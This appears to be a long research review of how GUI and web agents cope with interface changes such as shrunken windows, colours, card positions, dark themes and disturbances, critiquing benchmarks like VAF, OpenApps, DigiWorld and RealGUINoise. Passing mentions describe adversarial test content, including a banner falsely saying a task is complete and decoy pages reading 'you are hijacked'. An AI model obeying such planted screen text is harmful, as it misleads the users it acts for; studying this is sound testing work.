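| 4 | 8–12 | 50–70% | 21.4% | 91.6% |
| 5 | 10–15 | 30–50% | about 10% | 79.6% |

At level 5, a fifth of the boxes are inaccurate and 15.4% of the items have more than one valid target. These faults lower the scores, but they can't account for a fall to 10%. There is no human score on the same items for comparison. A button with half its label covered is harder for anyone, and in practice a person would move the other window first, which the test does not allow. Changing the number of windows is closer to a harmless change of layout, and the better models held up well under it.

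In *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result from a seemingly gentler change. They shrank a desktop screenshot and placed it as a window on a background picture, with nothing covering it. All 12 models they tested missed the target more often. The share of clicks that missed rose from 20.6% to 38.9% for UI-TARS-1.5 and from 41.2% to 73.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

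Size probably explains the difference. Zhao and colleagues pasted their windows at the original resolution, but Jandial and colleagues shrank theirs, so every control lost pixels, as it does when a user zooms out. The two tests use different screens and instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive. A bigger picture of the target doesn't always help, either. When Jandial and colleagues cropped the screenshot to the target and its close neighbours, UI-TARS-1.5's miss rate rose to 33.2%, perhaps because some instructions mentioned parts of the screen the crop removed.

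### Do newer and larger models cope better?

Wang and colleagues tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial ones. Jandial and colleagues included Operator, OpenAI's commercial agent from 2025. It had the lowest miss rate of the 12 models on the original screenshots, 13.5%, but this rose to 33.1% when the screenshot became a smaller window. That 19.5-point rise is about the same as UI-TARS-1.5's. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's miss rate rose from 28.4% to 54.8%, a somewhat smaller increase than the 7B version's.

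A larger model can be less consistent across the screen. In Li and colleagues' grid test, Qwen3-VL-8B fell below 80% accuracy in 8% of the cells and Qwen3-VL-32B in 46%. The larger model found the icon only 19% of the time in its weak cells. Its published scores imply an overall accuracy of about 61%, compared with 92% for the smaller model, so it had trouble with this test in general. The order reversed on the real ScreenSpot-Pro items, where accuracy dropped by 7.1 points for the 32B model and 16.1 for the 8B model when targets were in the weak region. The artificial icon seems to have exaggerated the larger model's weakness, and size alone is a poor guide to how consistently a model performs across the screen.

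Jahin and Parvez tested the most recent commercial models in these studies. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it clicked the correct control on only about 31% of the items. People who chose between the two candidates were right 96.9% of the time, though choosing is easier than pointing at an exact spot. Newer models can therefore still struggle with relational instructions. Each screenshot stayed the same, so the results don't show how these models respond to zoom or a new theme.

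Many newer benchmarks keep the screen size fixed, so they don't test whether models can still find a control when it changes. *PointerBench* (2026) uses a frame of 1,024 by 768 pixels throughout and lists the lack of other resolutions among its limitations. *IGG* (2026), which tests models on 16 imitation apps, fixes its main test at 1,440 by 900 because many apps rearrange themselves when the window changes size. A visible button may move into a menu, which changes the correct next action to opening the menu. In a smaller supplementary test with five window sizes, including an upright phone screen, a version of Qwen3-VL trained for these tasks beat the original at every size, by 11.1 to 17.3 points. Those leads don't show whether the trained model's own accuracy stays steady from one size to the next.

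## How appearance and position sway an agent's choice between items

When someone asks an agent for the best hotel in San Francisco, several hotels on the page might suit them, so there is no single correct click to score. A researcher can still count how often the agent picks a particular hotel, change how that hotel's entry looks, and count again.

*How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* tests how appearance and position affect an agent's choice, using a procedure called VAF on saved copies of five real pages: laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels on Booking and Expedia, and news on NPR. The target was always the first item on the page, and the researchers changed only its CSS, so its words stayed the same. They made 48 variants in eight families: background colour, text colour, font, font size, place on the page, order in the list, sharpness, and the size of the card (the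 box holding the item's picture and text).

The researchers tested four agents: UI-TARS 7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, GLM-4.1V-9B and OpenAI's computer-use agent. Each agent viewed the page through a window of 1,280 by 1,200 pixels and could scroll half a window at a time. The researchers prompted it to find the best item and to decide once it had found a good option. They ran 50 trials of each variant and calculated the target click rate, the share of trials in which the agent clicked the target. They also used another language model to read the agent's written reasoning and calculated the target mention rate, the share of trials in which that reasoning referred to the target.

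### Which changes drew clicks

Coloured backgrounds raised the click rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points across seven colours. Enlarging the card from 0.8 times its normal size raised the click rate by 12% at 1.2 times and by 20% at 1.5 times. Moving the target away from the top of the list lowered the click rate sharply. The table gives click rates in per cent, averaged over the sites.

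| Version of the target | UI-TARS | OpenAI | Qwen3-VL | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.6 | 36.4 | 32.0 | 28.0 |
| Moved to the sidebar | 6.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 13.0 |
| Moved to the end of the list | 11.1 | 0.8 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Most-clicked variant | 40.9 (24-pixel text) | 49.6 (orange background) | 68.0 (card at 1.5 times) | 77.0 (green background) |

The same edit can make one agent click an item more often and another click it less. On a purple background (#9c27b0), GLM's click rate fell to 6.0% while OpenAI's rose to 44.5%. Poor legibility might explain GLM's drop, but Qwen3-VL's rate rose to 55.0% on another purple that leaves the text about as hard to read. If Booking's dark text kept its usual colour, its contrast ratio would be about 2.8:1 on the first purple, compared with 8.1:1 on the orange background, where GLM's click rate was 66.0%.

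Blurring the whole card generally lowered the rate more than blurring only the picture. A one-pixel blur of the card cut OpenAI's rate from 36.4% to 6.4%, compared with 23.3% when only the picture was blurred. The researchers conclude that agents rely mainly on the text. Qwen3-VL's results don't fit that conclusion. Blurring the picture by one, two and four pixels lowered its rate to 6.0%, 7.0% and 10.0%, and none of the card blurs was among its ten worst variants. Oddly, the mildest picture blur lowered its rate the most.

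Text colour and font had no consistent effect across agents, but their effect on an individual agent could be large. Setting the font to Arial doubled GLM's click rate to 56.0% and cut Qwen3-VL's to 10.0%. Amazon's text was already in Arial, so the edit should have changed very little on that page.

### Overlooked or passed over?

An agent that doesn't click an item may never have noticed it, or may have considered it and preferred another. The mention rate is meant to distinguish these cases. Moving the target to the sidebar lowered the mention rate from 55.6% to 15.5% for UI-TARS, but only from 64.8% to 45.0% for OpenAI's agent, even though that agent's clicks on the target almost disappeared.

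A rough calculation shows how much of each drop in clicks the drop in mentions could explain. If the agent still clicked the target as often per mention as before, then

expected click rate = original click rate × (new mention rate / original mention rate).

That gives 7.1% for UI-TARS, close to the actual 6.0%, so UI-TARS may just have missed the item. For OpenAI's agent it gives 25.3%, far above the actual 5.5%, so that agent seems to have detected the item fairly often without choosing it.

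The same calculation casts doubt on the researchers' explanation that bright backgrounds influence choices by attracting attention. An orange background raised the OpenAI agent's mentions of the item by only 2 points but its clicks by 13. With a cyan background, mentions fell slightly and clicks rose by 12 points. Colour may have made the item more appealing to this agent without making it more noticeable.

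GLM's results undermine the above assumption that a mention means the agent noticed the item. With a green background, GLM clicked the target in 77.0% of trials but mentioned it in only 39.8%, so in at least 37% of trials it clicked the target without a recorded mention. The judging model looks for the item's name or a clear description, so it may have missed vaguer references such as "the highlighted hotel".

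Mentions can also overstate how much an agent considered an item. The prompt required agents to begin all their reasoning by listing the items on the screen, and an agent can copy a name without considering the item. When the target was in the page header, GLM mentioned it in 92.0% of trials but clicked it in 14.0%. More generally, a model can write a plausible explanation that leaves out what determined its choice.

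A low mention rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agent overlooked an item on the screen. When the target came last, OpenAI's agent mentioned it in 14.8% of trials, perhaps because the agent usually chose another item before scrolling that far, as the prompt allowed. A log of which items came into view would show whether this happened without relying on the agent's reasoning.

### One target per page and about 50 tests

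In VAF, the target starts in first place, so any move puts it in a less prominent position. The results therefore can't show whether the sidebar is worse than, say, fifth place in the list, or whether a coloured background would help an item that starts halfway down. VAF also has only five targets. With 50 trials per site, a click rate near 30% on one site is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, and the average of five such sites by about 6.

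The appendix gives p-values for about 50 variants. If appearance had no effect, two or three would be below 0.05 by chance. At least 15 are, so chance can't explain the whole pattern, but some individual results could still be false positives. Only three variants pass if the threshold is divided by 50, to 0.001: last place in the list, the mildest blur of the card, and the orange background.

Some of these p-values also do not match the researchers' summary, in which text colour is a minor factor and card size a strong one. Purple text has a p-value of about 0.001, while the largest card has one of 0.08. The sidebar's p-value is 0.28, even though all four agents clicked far less often there. The test may have had few pairs, because some variants could not be applied to every site. OpenAI's sidebar rate of 5.5% is 11 clicks in 200, which fits four sites with 50 trials each but not five. The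 sidebar and original-page rates may therefore come from different sets of sites, which makes the size of the drop less certain.

### Shuffling the positions

Random placement measures the effect of position more cleanly because no product always has the best spot. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and number of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored" at random. They generated 500 such pages for each of eight product categories.

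They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which gives every product a score U and assumes that

chance of choosing product j = e^(U_j) / Σ e^(U_k),

where the sum runs over all the products on the page. The score adds up separate contributions from position, price, rating, labels and the product itself. A contribution of 1 multiplies the product's odds against any other by e, or about 2.7.

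Being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Column preferences differed, with GPT-4.1 strongly favouring the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. An earlier preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, so a model update can reverse the effect of row position.

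These preferences don't depend on seeing the page. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a text list, the models still favoured particular ranks, mostly near the top. Some of the seemingly visual preferences in VAF may likewise be preferences for whatever comes early in the input.

More recent models also respond to position. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash pictures of supermarket shelves with 12 products, each marked with a letter. Across 12 arrangements, every product appeared once in every position. The letters ran in reading order, in reverse or at random, so a similar logit model could separate the letter's effect from the position's.

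Placing a product on the top shelf instead of the bottom one multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.9 to 3.3, although the estimate for GPT-6 Luna is very uncertain. The models identified named products on the lower shelves about as well as on the top one, so poor reading of the lower shelves can't explain this. When Kim and colleagues turned the picture upside down but kept the letters upright, Claude and Qwen favoured the bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the image. When the four shelves came as separate pictures in random order, both models favoured whichever came first.

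Labeling a product "A" also raised its odds of being chosen, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.8 compared with an average letter in the same position. VAF avoids this problem because its agents click on coordinates, but some web agents choose among marks that software draws on the screenshot.

### How people compare

VAF includes no human participants, but the direction of its effects matches the research on human attention mentioned earlier, which also found that people neglect sidebars. Three other experiments partly address whether the effects are larger in agents than in people.

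Kim and colleagues compare their models with 348 shoppers in an earlier study who chose from life-size projections of shelf photographs. Products had an 8.8% share of the shoppers' choices on the top shelf and 7.9% on the bottom, a ratio of 1.1, and the difference was not statistically significant. The models preferred the top shelf much more strongly, though they saw different products from the shoppers. Kim and colleagues also put a yellow frame around one product, which multiplied its share of the models' choices by 4.4 to 5.8. They have no data on how the frame affects human shoppers.

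Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave the same 50 pairs of products to 30 people and to agents built on 17 models. Seeing a product first changed people's choices by 4 points, a higher rating by 5, a lower price by 9.4, and a persuasive line such as "best seller" by 9.9. The largest effect of these factors on an agent was more than 90 points. Some of this sensitivity may be reasonable, because a product's rating is a better reason to choose it than its position. The agents read the page's code, without screenshots, so the comparison covers order and content but not visual style.

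People were also easily swayed in the third experiment. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) instructed an image editor to make photographs of products, hotels, houses and job candidates more appealing while keeping the subject the same. The first round of edits made nine models roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to choose an image, and the 154 human participants 26 to 32 points more likely. However, the edits included better furniture and more plants, so a person who preferred the edited hotel room may have had good reason to.

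When a procedure used a model's feedback to refine the edits further, most of the models strongly preferred the images from one refinement method to those from another. GPT-5.2, for example, chose images from the first method with a probability of 67% and images from the second with 21%. People chose the two at nearly equal rates, 52% and 51%. The human sample was too small to detect a slight preference, but a gap as large as GPT-5.2's would have been obvious.

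### Bias or a sensible use of cues?

When a request is vague and an agent knows nothing else about its user, it could reasonably treat an item's position and styling as weak evidence of quality. Shops often put their best matches first and highlight items they recommend, while sidebars often hold adverts. A person might use similar cues to pick out the most important button on a page.

That defence is stronger for VAF's real pages than for the shuffled ones. In the imitation shop, position carried no information about quality, though a single page did not reveal this. Telling the models to ignore position should have removed any deliberate reliance on it, but it reduced the effect only slightly. A shared convention of web design also does not easily explain why three models preferred different columns, or why Claude and Qwen favoured the bottom shelf once it was at the top of the picture.

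The effect can also cost the user money. Allouah and colleagues estimate that a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 buying it less often. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move would offset a price increase of about 17%. In another of their tests, the listings were copies that differed in little besides position, except that one was slightly cheaper. GPT-4.1 still chose a more expensive copy about 9% of the time.

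Agents choose much more reliably when the request is precise. When Kim and colleagues described a need that only one product on the shelf could meet, such as coffee to drink late in the evening without losing sleep, the three models chose that product 90% to 96% of the time. They chose it at least 91% of the time even when it was on the bottom shelf. VAF used only open requests for the best item, so it can't show whether an orange card would still attract an agent told to find a hotel with parking for under $200.

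## Completing tasks in apps with changed themes and fonts

To add "Buy milk" to a to-do list, an agent has to open the right app, find the text field, type the words and save them. A theme that makes a control harder to find can cause the whole task to fail. Ullrich and colleagues at Meta and two American universities released OpenApps in November 2025 to measure how often this happens.

OpenApps consists of six small working apps that run in a browser: a to-do list, a calendar, a messenger, a map, a shop and a code editor. Each app reads its appearance and data from an editable text file. The calendar's file, for example, sets the colours, font, spacing, roundness of the buttons and every event already in the calendar. An experimenter can change the theme without changing the data, or the reverse.

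The fifteen tasks are short ones, such as putting a product in the cart, sending Bob a message or deleting a calendar event. A program compares the app's complete state with the state that the task should produce, so an agent that adds the requested item but also deletes another one fails.

The six apps come in eight versions, and each version applies to all six apps. The default has a light theme. Three versions change only the appearance, using a dark theme, a black-and-white theme or a font that imitates handwriting (Brush Script MT). The other four change only the content, using long descriptions, misleading descriptions, adversarial text (such as a banner with a message that the task is complete) or a German translation.

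Ullrich and colleagues ran the agents more than 10,000 times. They count seven agents, but their result tables name six models. GPT-4o appears both with and without the accessibility tree, which may explain the difference. In the main results, UI-TARS-1.5-7B receives only screenshots, while the other five models also receive the tree.

### Results for appearance alone

The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over all fifteen tasks. The last two columns show the gap in percentage points between a model's best and worst success rates, first across the appearance versions and then across the content versions, with the default included in both.

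| Model | Default | Dark | Black and white | Brush font | Appearance gap | Content gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 81 | 82 | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 | 69 | 77 | 76 | 8 | 7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41 | 5 | 42 | 43 | 38 | 23 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 21 | 12 | 29 | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 21 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Three runs of each task make 45 runs per version, although some versions seem to have had more. With so few runs, the difference between two versions is uncertain by up to about 21 points either way. Only UI-TARS's drop in the dark theme is clearly larger than that. Kimi-VL's 17-point gap between the dark and black-and-white themes is borderline, because the uncertainty is about 16 points at such low success rates. That gap is also the largest of six possible comparisons between four versions, which makes it more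 likely to be due to chance. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA fail almost every task even before the changes, so their scores have little room to fall.

The handwriting font changed no model's score by more than 6 points, and four of the six models did slightly better with it. In a smaller test, agents had to add items to the to-do list when it was displayed in three popular fonts and three popular colour palettes. UI-TARS always succeeded except with Roboto, when it succeeded 33% of the time. Roboto is a plain, very common typeface, and 33% may mean one success in three runs, so this is weak evidence of a problem with fonts.

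### Where 63% and 4% come from

According to the paper's abstract, Kimi-VL's average success varies from 63% to 4% across app versions. In the full results, it ranges from 29% in the black-and-white theme to 2% in German and with adversarial text. The abstract's figures come from a chart that excludes tasks an agent never completed in any version. If seven of Kimi-VL's fifteen tasks remained after this exclusion, 29% would become 62% and 2% would become 4%, which matches the abstract apart from rounding.

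So the 4% probably comes from a change in content. Changes in appearance alone took Kimi-VL from 29% to 12%, or from about 62% to 26% on those seven tasks. That range is still wide, but much less dramatic than the headline result.

Leaving out unsolved tasks is defensible, because a task that an agent always fails can't show sensitivity to any change. Leaving them out also enlarges every remaining difference, by a factor of about two for Kimi-VL. Since each agent fails different tasks, the averages in the chart cover different sets of tasks and can't be used to compare agents fairly.

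Ullrich and colleagues also list, for each model, the task whose success rate varied most. For Kimi-VL, this was opening a named page, where success ranged from 0% in the German version to 100%. In the four appearance versions, it stayed between 88% and 100%. Qwen2.5-VL completed the same task at most 6% of the time in any appearance version, but 90% with long descriptions and 100% with misleading ones. It is hard to see why misleading descriptions would make the task easier, so a model's score in a version is a poor measure of that version's difficulty.

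GPT-4o's success rate varied most on the task of forwarding a message, from 7% in the default version to 43% with the handwriting font. Those percentages would fit 1 success in 14 runs and 3 in 7. With those counts, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. Chance is an even more plausible explanation for a task singled out because it varied most, so the font may have had no effect.

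Results for single tasks are especially uncertain with only three runs. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the Wilson interval for samples this small. For three successes in three runs, the interval extends from 44% to 100%.

### Spread within one version and across all of them

Most agent benchmarks use one fixed version of each app. Repeated runs then show how steady an agent is in that version, but not how it would cope with another. Ullrich and colleagues compare the two kinds of variation. They score each run 1 for success and 0 for failure, calculate the standard deviation of the scores within one version, and then do the same for the runs from all versions together. If the success rate is p, the standard deviation is

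spread = √(p(1 − p)).

It is 0 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the agent succeeds half the time.

UI-TARS's attempts to delete a saved place from the map show how testing only an app's default version can make an agent look more dependable than it is. The agent succeeded 93% of the time in the default version and every time in the black-and-white, handwriting-font and German versions. It succeeded 20% of the time with misleading descriptions, and never in the dark theme, with long text or with adversarial text. Within the default version, the standard deviation of the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) is √(0.933 × 0.067), or 0.25. Across all eight versions, weighted equally, the success rate is 52% and the standard deviation is 0.50.

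With only the four appearance versions, the success rate is 73% and the spread 0.44. The squared spread, or variance, also splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within versions + variance of the versions' success rates.

The total variation on this task is 0.196 (0.016 + 0.180), and 0.180 of it, or 92%, comes from differences between versions. UI-TARS varied most on this task, and the share would be lower for an average task.

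Ullrich and colleagues report that the spread in results for UI-TARS, Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL was often more than twice as large across versions as within a fixed version. These figures combine the effects of changes in appearance and content, so they can't show how much a new theme contributes. A model that always fails a task also has the same spread, zero, as one that always succeeds. This was the case for all six models when duplicating a calendar event in the default version, where none of them succeeded.

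### The dark theme on three screen sizes

Ullrich and colleagues suggest that the dark theme's lower contrast may have harmed UI-TARS, but their own test of screen resolution makes this doubtful. The table gives success rates for UI-TARS in per cent. They are higher than in the main results, so they probably come from a different set of tasks.

| Screen | Default | Black and white | Brush font | Dark |
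|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,920 × 1,080 | 69 | 64 | 76 | 6 |
| 1,280 × 720 | 63 | 52 | 70 | 61 |
| 480 × 320 | 48 | 42 | 42 | 47 |

In three of the versions, success rose with screen size. In the dark theme, it rose from 47% to 61% and then fell to 6% on the largest screen. Low contrast alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The theme's colours, and therefore the contrast ratio between text and background, should be the same on all three screens, and on the two smaller ones the model did about as well in the dark theme as in the default.

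Contrast could still matter in combination with size. If the software shrank the largest screenshots before the model received them, thin letters would have become smaller and fainter. But then the handwriting font should also have scored lower on the largest screen, and it had the highest score in the table.

A larger browser window also shows more of a page and may change its layout. Li and colleagues found that UI-TARS points less accurately in some parts of the screen than in others, so the layout could affect its success. Layout can't be the whole explanation either, because the default theme presumably has the same layout and UI-TARS did well with it. The problem occurs only when the dark colours and the large screen are combined.

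Another possibility is that the test was faulty. D'Oro and colleagues note that OpenApps doesn't automatically check that its tasks remain possible in every configuration. GPT-4o completed 81% of tasks in the dark theme, so the apps still worked. But GPT-4o can click an element by its number in the accessibility tree, so a control the browser drew badly might not have stopped it. Inspecting the dark screenshots and testing a few window sizes between 1,280 and 1,920 pixels wide could help identify such a fault.

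Until then, the 5% in the main results is better described as a failure in one dark theme, probably on one screen size, than as a general weakness in dark mode. Developers who tested UI-TARS only in the default theme would choose the largest screen, and the agent would then fail almost completely for users of the dark theme.

### What the agents did differently

Ullrich and colleagues also counted three kinds of behaviour that often accompany failure. A loop is an action or short series of actions that the agent repeats several times in a row. An invalid action is a command that the test software can't carry out. The third measure is the share of runs in which the agent visited an app or page unrelated to the task. The table gives the results for UI-TARS.

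| | Default | Black and white | Brush font | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops per run | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Invalid actions per run | 2.12 | 1.88 | 1.91 | 0.71 |
| Runs with an irrelevant visit | 5% | 5% | 2% | 50% |

Looping increased in the dark theme, but it may be a result of failure rather than a cause. Across all agents, failed runs averaged 1.5 loops and successful runs 0.2. An agent that can't find a button may click the same spot until it runs out of steps. UI-TARS failed far more often in the dark theme, so more loops are to be expected there whatever caused the failures.

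The irrelevant visits are more informative because they suggest that many dark-theme runs went wrong when UI-TARS chose an app. Ullrich and colleagues interpret such visits as misunderstandings of what the user wants. But UI-TARS received the same instructions in every theme and rarely made such visits in the others, so it may have interpreted the request correctly and clicked the wrong link.

Invalid actions were least common in the dark theme, where UI-TARS did worst. Ullrich and colleagues call these actions hallucinations and state that UI-TARS is five times more likely to produce them in some versions than in others, but their table shows a range from 0.71 in the dark theme to 2.60 with adversarial text, a little less than a factor of four. The most common invalid commands from UI-TARS include "finished" and "wait". UI-TARS learned both in training, but the test software doesn't recognise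 them in that form. For this model, the count therefore seems to measure a mismatch between two command formats more than a tendency to invent things. UI-TARS would write "finished" less often if it seldom classified a task as complete, which could explain the low number in the dark theme.

The other agents' behaviour depended much less on appearance. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o made no irrelevant visits in any of the four appearance versions. Kimi-VL made them in 25% of runs with the default appearance, 18% with the handwriting font and 30% with the dark theme.

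### With and without the accessibility tree

A new colour or font normally leaves the accessibility tree unchanged, so a new theme should affect an agent less if it receives the tree. Ullrich and colleagues compared GPT-4o with and without the tree on the simple tasks of opening pages and adding to-do items and calendar events.

| Agent | Default | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, screenshot and tree | 100% | 100% |
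| GPT-4o, screenshot only | 11% | 11% |
| UI-TARS, screenshot only | 67% | 0% |

GPT-4o did far better with the tree than without it, but the comparison can't show whether the tree makes an agent more robust to restyling. With the tree, the tasks were too easy for a theme to matter. Without it, GPT-4o failed nearly all of them in both themes, probably because it had to give the coordinates of each control and wasn't good at doing so. A useful comparison would need a model that completes perhaps two-thirds of the tasks from screenshots alone.

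If an agent with the accessibility tree also failed under a new theme, illegible labels could not be the whole cause, because the tree would still supply their text. The screenshot would have to be misleading the agent in some other way, for example by making the wrong item look selected. OpenApps offers no firm example of this. Kimi-VL had the tree and its success rate fell from 21% to 12% in the dark theme, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 75% to 69%, but both drops are small enough to be chance. Testing the same model with only the tree would help, because any difference between themes would then have to be ordinary variation between runs.

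*Affora*, which tested small and mid-sized models from the GPT-5.6 family, comes closer to such a comparison. It displayed five interface components in sixteen themes while keeping the underlying page structure the same. Agents that read the page structure completed 99.5% of the tasks, the same as with the browser's standard styling. Agents that worked from images completed 92%, compared with 94% with the standard styling. The tasks were short and both groups scored close to the maximum, so a harder test might show a larger effect.

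Agents that read a page's structure have a different weakness, because changes to the page's code can affect them. *Affora* also built sixty components in plain HTML and again with eight popular component libraries. The tasks were equivalent for a person, but success fell from 91% with plain HTML to between 68% and 87% with the libraries. Common problems included menu choices that appeared in the page's structure only after a click, and controls whose current state was missing from it. In one series of repairs, correcting the labels and roles of controls raised success from 43% to 67%, and adding the missing choices and states raised it to 90%. Companies often replace code as well as colours when they redesign a site, so an agent that reads the structure could fail on the new version even if the new colours had no effect on it.

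### Newer models

All the models tested in OpenApps date from 2025 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the theme tests with newer models. Researchers still use the apps for other studies. For example, *Capable but Careless* (2026) ran fifteen agents in OpenApps to study whether they share private information appropriately. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* includes instructions for installing OpenApps as a ready-made test environment, which should make it easier to repeat the theme tests.

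DigiWorld is a set of 15 imitation phone apps that D'Oro and colleagues built at Meta. Each app has about ten themes, ten sets of data and ten starting screens, and the agents receive only screenshots. In April 2026, the researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro on 387 tasks, some of which combined several steps.

A high score in an environment that never changes doesn't prove that an agent can read the screen. In one experiment, researchers recorded successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and wrote a script that repeated the same clicks and keystrokes regardless of what was on the screen. On OSWorld, where every task starts from the same state, the script succeeded 71.1% of the time and the model 70.6%. On DigiWorld, where themes, data and starting screens vary, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

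D'Oro and colleagues isolated the effect of a theme by comparing configurations that differed only in theme and averaging the absolute change in success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, a new theme changed the rate by 16.1 points on average, compared with 18.6 for changing the details of the task, 17.1 for changing the data and 14.4 for changing the starting screen. The effect of a theme ranged from 5.1 points in one of the shopping apps to 30.8 in the video app. Themes in DigiWorld can alter layout density as well as colours and fonts, so the effect isn't purely one of style.

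These averages ignore the direction of each change, so like a flip rate they also pick up ordinary variation between runs. The paper's cost estimate allows 20 runs per task for each model. If those runs were spread evenly over ten themes, each theme would have only two, and on a task with an even chance of success, two identical themes would differ by about 38 points on average. Random variation is smaller for most tasks, which are easier or harder than that, but it could still account for much of the 16 points. It would also explain why four very different kinds of change had such similar effects. D'Oro and colleagues report no comparison of a theme with itself, so it isn't possible to tell how much a new theme affects these models.

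## Completing tasks on phones and websites under everyday interface changes

Ullrich and colleagues built OpenApps for testing, so they could switch a theme without changing anything else on the screen. Interfaces in daily use change in messier ways. A user turns a phone sideways, a banner covers half a page, and two people who open the same app see different items in it. B-MoCA (2024), an early benchmark of such variation, tested agents on phone tasks while randomising device settings, including interface layout and language. Three studies from 2026 test newer models under a wider range of changes.

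### Forty-two disturbances

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 172 tasks on saved copies of real websites, such as Google, the BBC and Amazon, and 35 tasks in five open-source Android apps. The researchers added disturbances by injecting code into the saved pages and editing the apps' source code. Each agent tried each task three times on the clean version and three times on the disturbed one, with at most ten steps per try. A task counted as completed on a version if at least one of the three tries on that version succeeded.

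The 42 types of disturbance fall into four categories. Visual disturbances affect what the agent sees, and temporal ones include slow loading and incoming calls. Behavioural ones change how the page responds, for example by requiring a CAPTCHA, and logical ones add misleading or ambiguous content. The test covered seven agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to the screen. Six used GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, used Claude Opus 4.8.

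All seven agents completed fewer tasks under disturbance, with relative drops from 13.8% to 78.6%. A relative drop is the loss as a share of the clean score, so it makes weak agents look more fragile. Self-Operating Computer, the most successful web agent, fell from 85.6% of tasks to 71.4%, and WebVoyager fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. They lost about the same number of percentage points (14.2 and 13.4), but their relative drops were 16.6% and 42.9%.

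Counting the best of three tries adds to this effect. Suppose a disturbance cuts both a strong and a weak agent's chance of success on each try by a third. If the strong agent's chance falls from 90% to 60%, its chance of at least one success in three tries falls from 99.9% to 93.6%, a relative drop of 6%. If the weak agent's chance falls from 30% to 20%, its chance of at least one success falls from 65.7% to 48.8%, a relative drop of 26%.

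### Which disturbances change only the appearance?

Visual disturbances did the least damage of the four categories. Averaged over the agents, they lowered success by 16.0% in relative terms, compared with 23.1% for behavioural, 26.7% for logical and 35.3% for temporal disturbances. On the web, the visual category includes changes of appearance, such as new fonts, smaller or paler text, tighter spacing, text shadows, inverted brightness and blur, but also cookie banners, autoplaying videos, pop-ups with a tiny close button, and a switch to another language.

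The average can be misleading, because two of these disturbances had very different effects. Blurring a page and removing its colour barely lowered success, while embedding a second web page in the first lowered it by 100%. The 16.0% average could therefore come largely from added windows and very little from restyling. Wu and colleagues don't publish success rates for the other fonts, sizes and colours. If they spread the web tasks evenly, each type of disturbance had only four or five, so even the near-zero result for blur is imprecise.

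AppAgent and Mobile-Agent-E each completed 14 of the 35 tasks on the clean phones. Visual disturbances lowered AppAgent's success by 62.5% (five eighths) and Mobile-Agent-E's by 12.5% (one eighth). These fractions require a multiple of eight, and each agent had only 14 successes in total, so eight of them must have been in the visual category. The table gives the number of tasks completed.

| Agent | Visual, clean | Visual, disturbed | Other, clean | Other, disturbed |
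|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppAgent | 8 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

AppAgent's overall drop from 14 to 3 is the 78.6% figure at the top of the headline range. More than half of that drop came from incoming calls, notifications and keyboard disturbances. The visual changes were a dark translucent layer, smaller text and controls, rotation to landscape, and a full-screen advert when the app opens. Eight tasks across four such different changes are too few to show whether rotation or small text is a problem, and Wu and colleagues give no separate figures for them.

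They compare agents by the input each receives and how it selects a control. The last column of the table shows the relative drop under visual disturbances.

| Agent | Receives | Selects a control by | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Text from its tools | Tool command | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | Coordinates | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | Coordinates | 10.1% |
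| Mobile-Agent-E | Screenshot, recognised text and icons | Coordinates | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Marked screenshot, element text | Element | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Screenshot, DOM | Element | 41.4% |
| AppAgent | Labelled screenshot, element list | Element | 62.5% |

The agents that pick from a list of elements lost the most. Colours and fonts are unlikely to be the main problem, because a restyled page normally keeps the same elements, and in *Affora* agents that read the page structure did equally well in every theme. Banners and embedded pages are a likelier cause of Browser-Use's losses because they add elements to the DOM. OpenManus received no screenshots, so blur and colour can hardly have affected it, yet its drop is about the same as Claude's. Wu and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because the agents differ in many ways.

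The safety results need the same caution. The share of Claude Computer Use's runs that avoided unsafe actions fell from 98.6% to 78.6% across all disturbances. But some of the disturbances are decoys that lead to a page with the message "you are hijacked", and clicking one counts as unsafe, so the drop is not evidence that a change such as a new font makes an agent dangerous.

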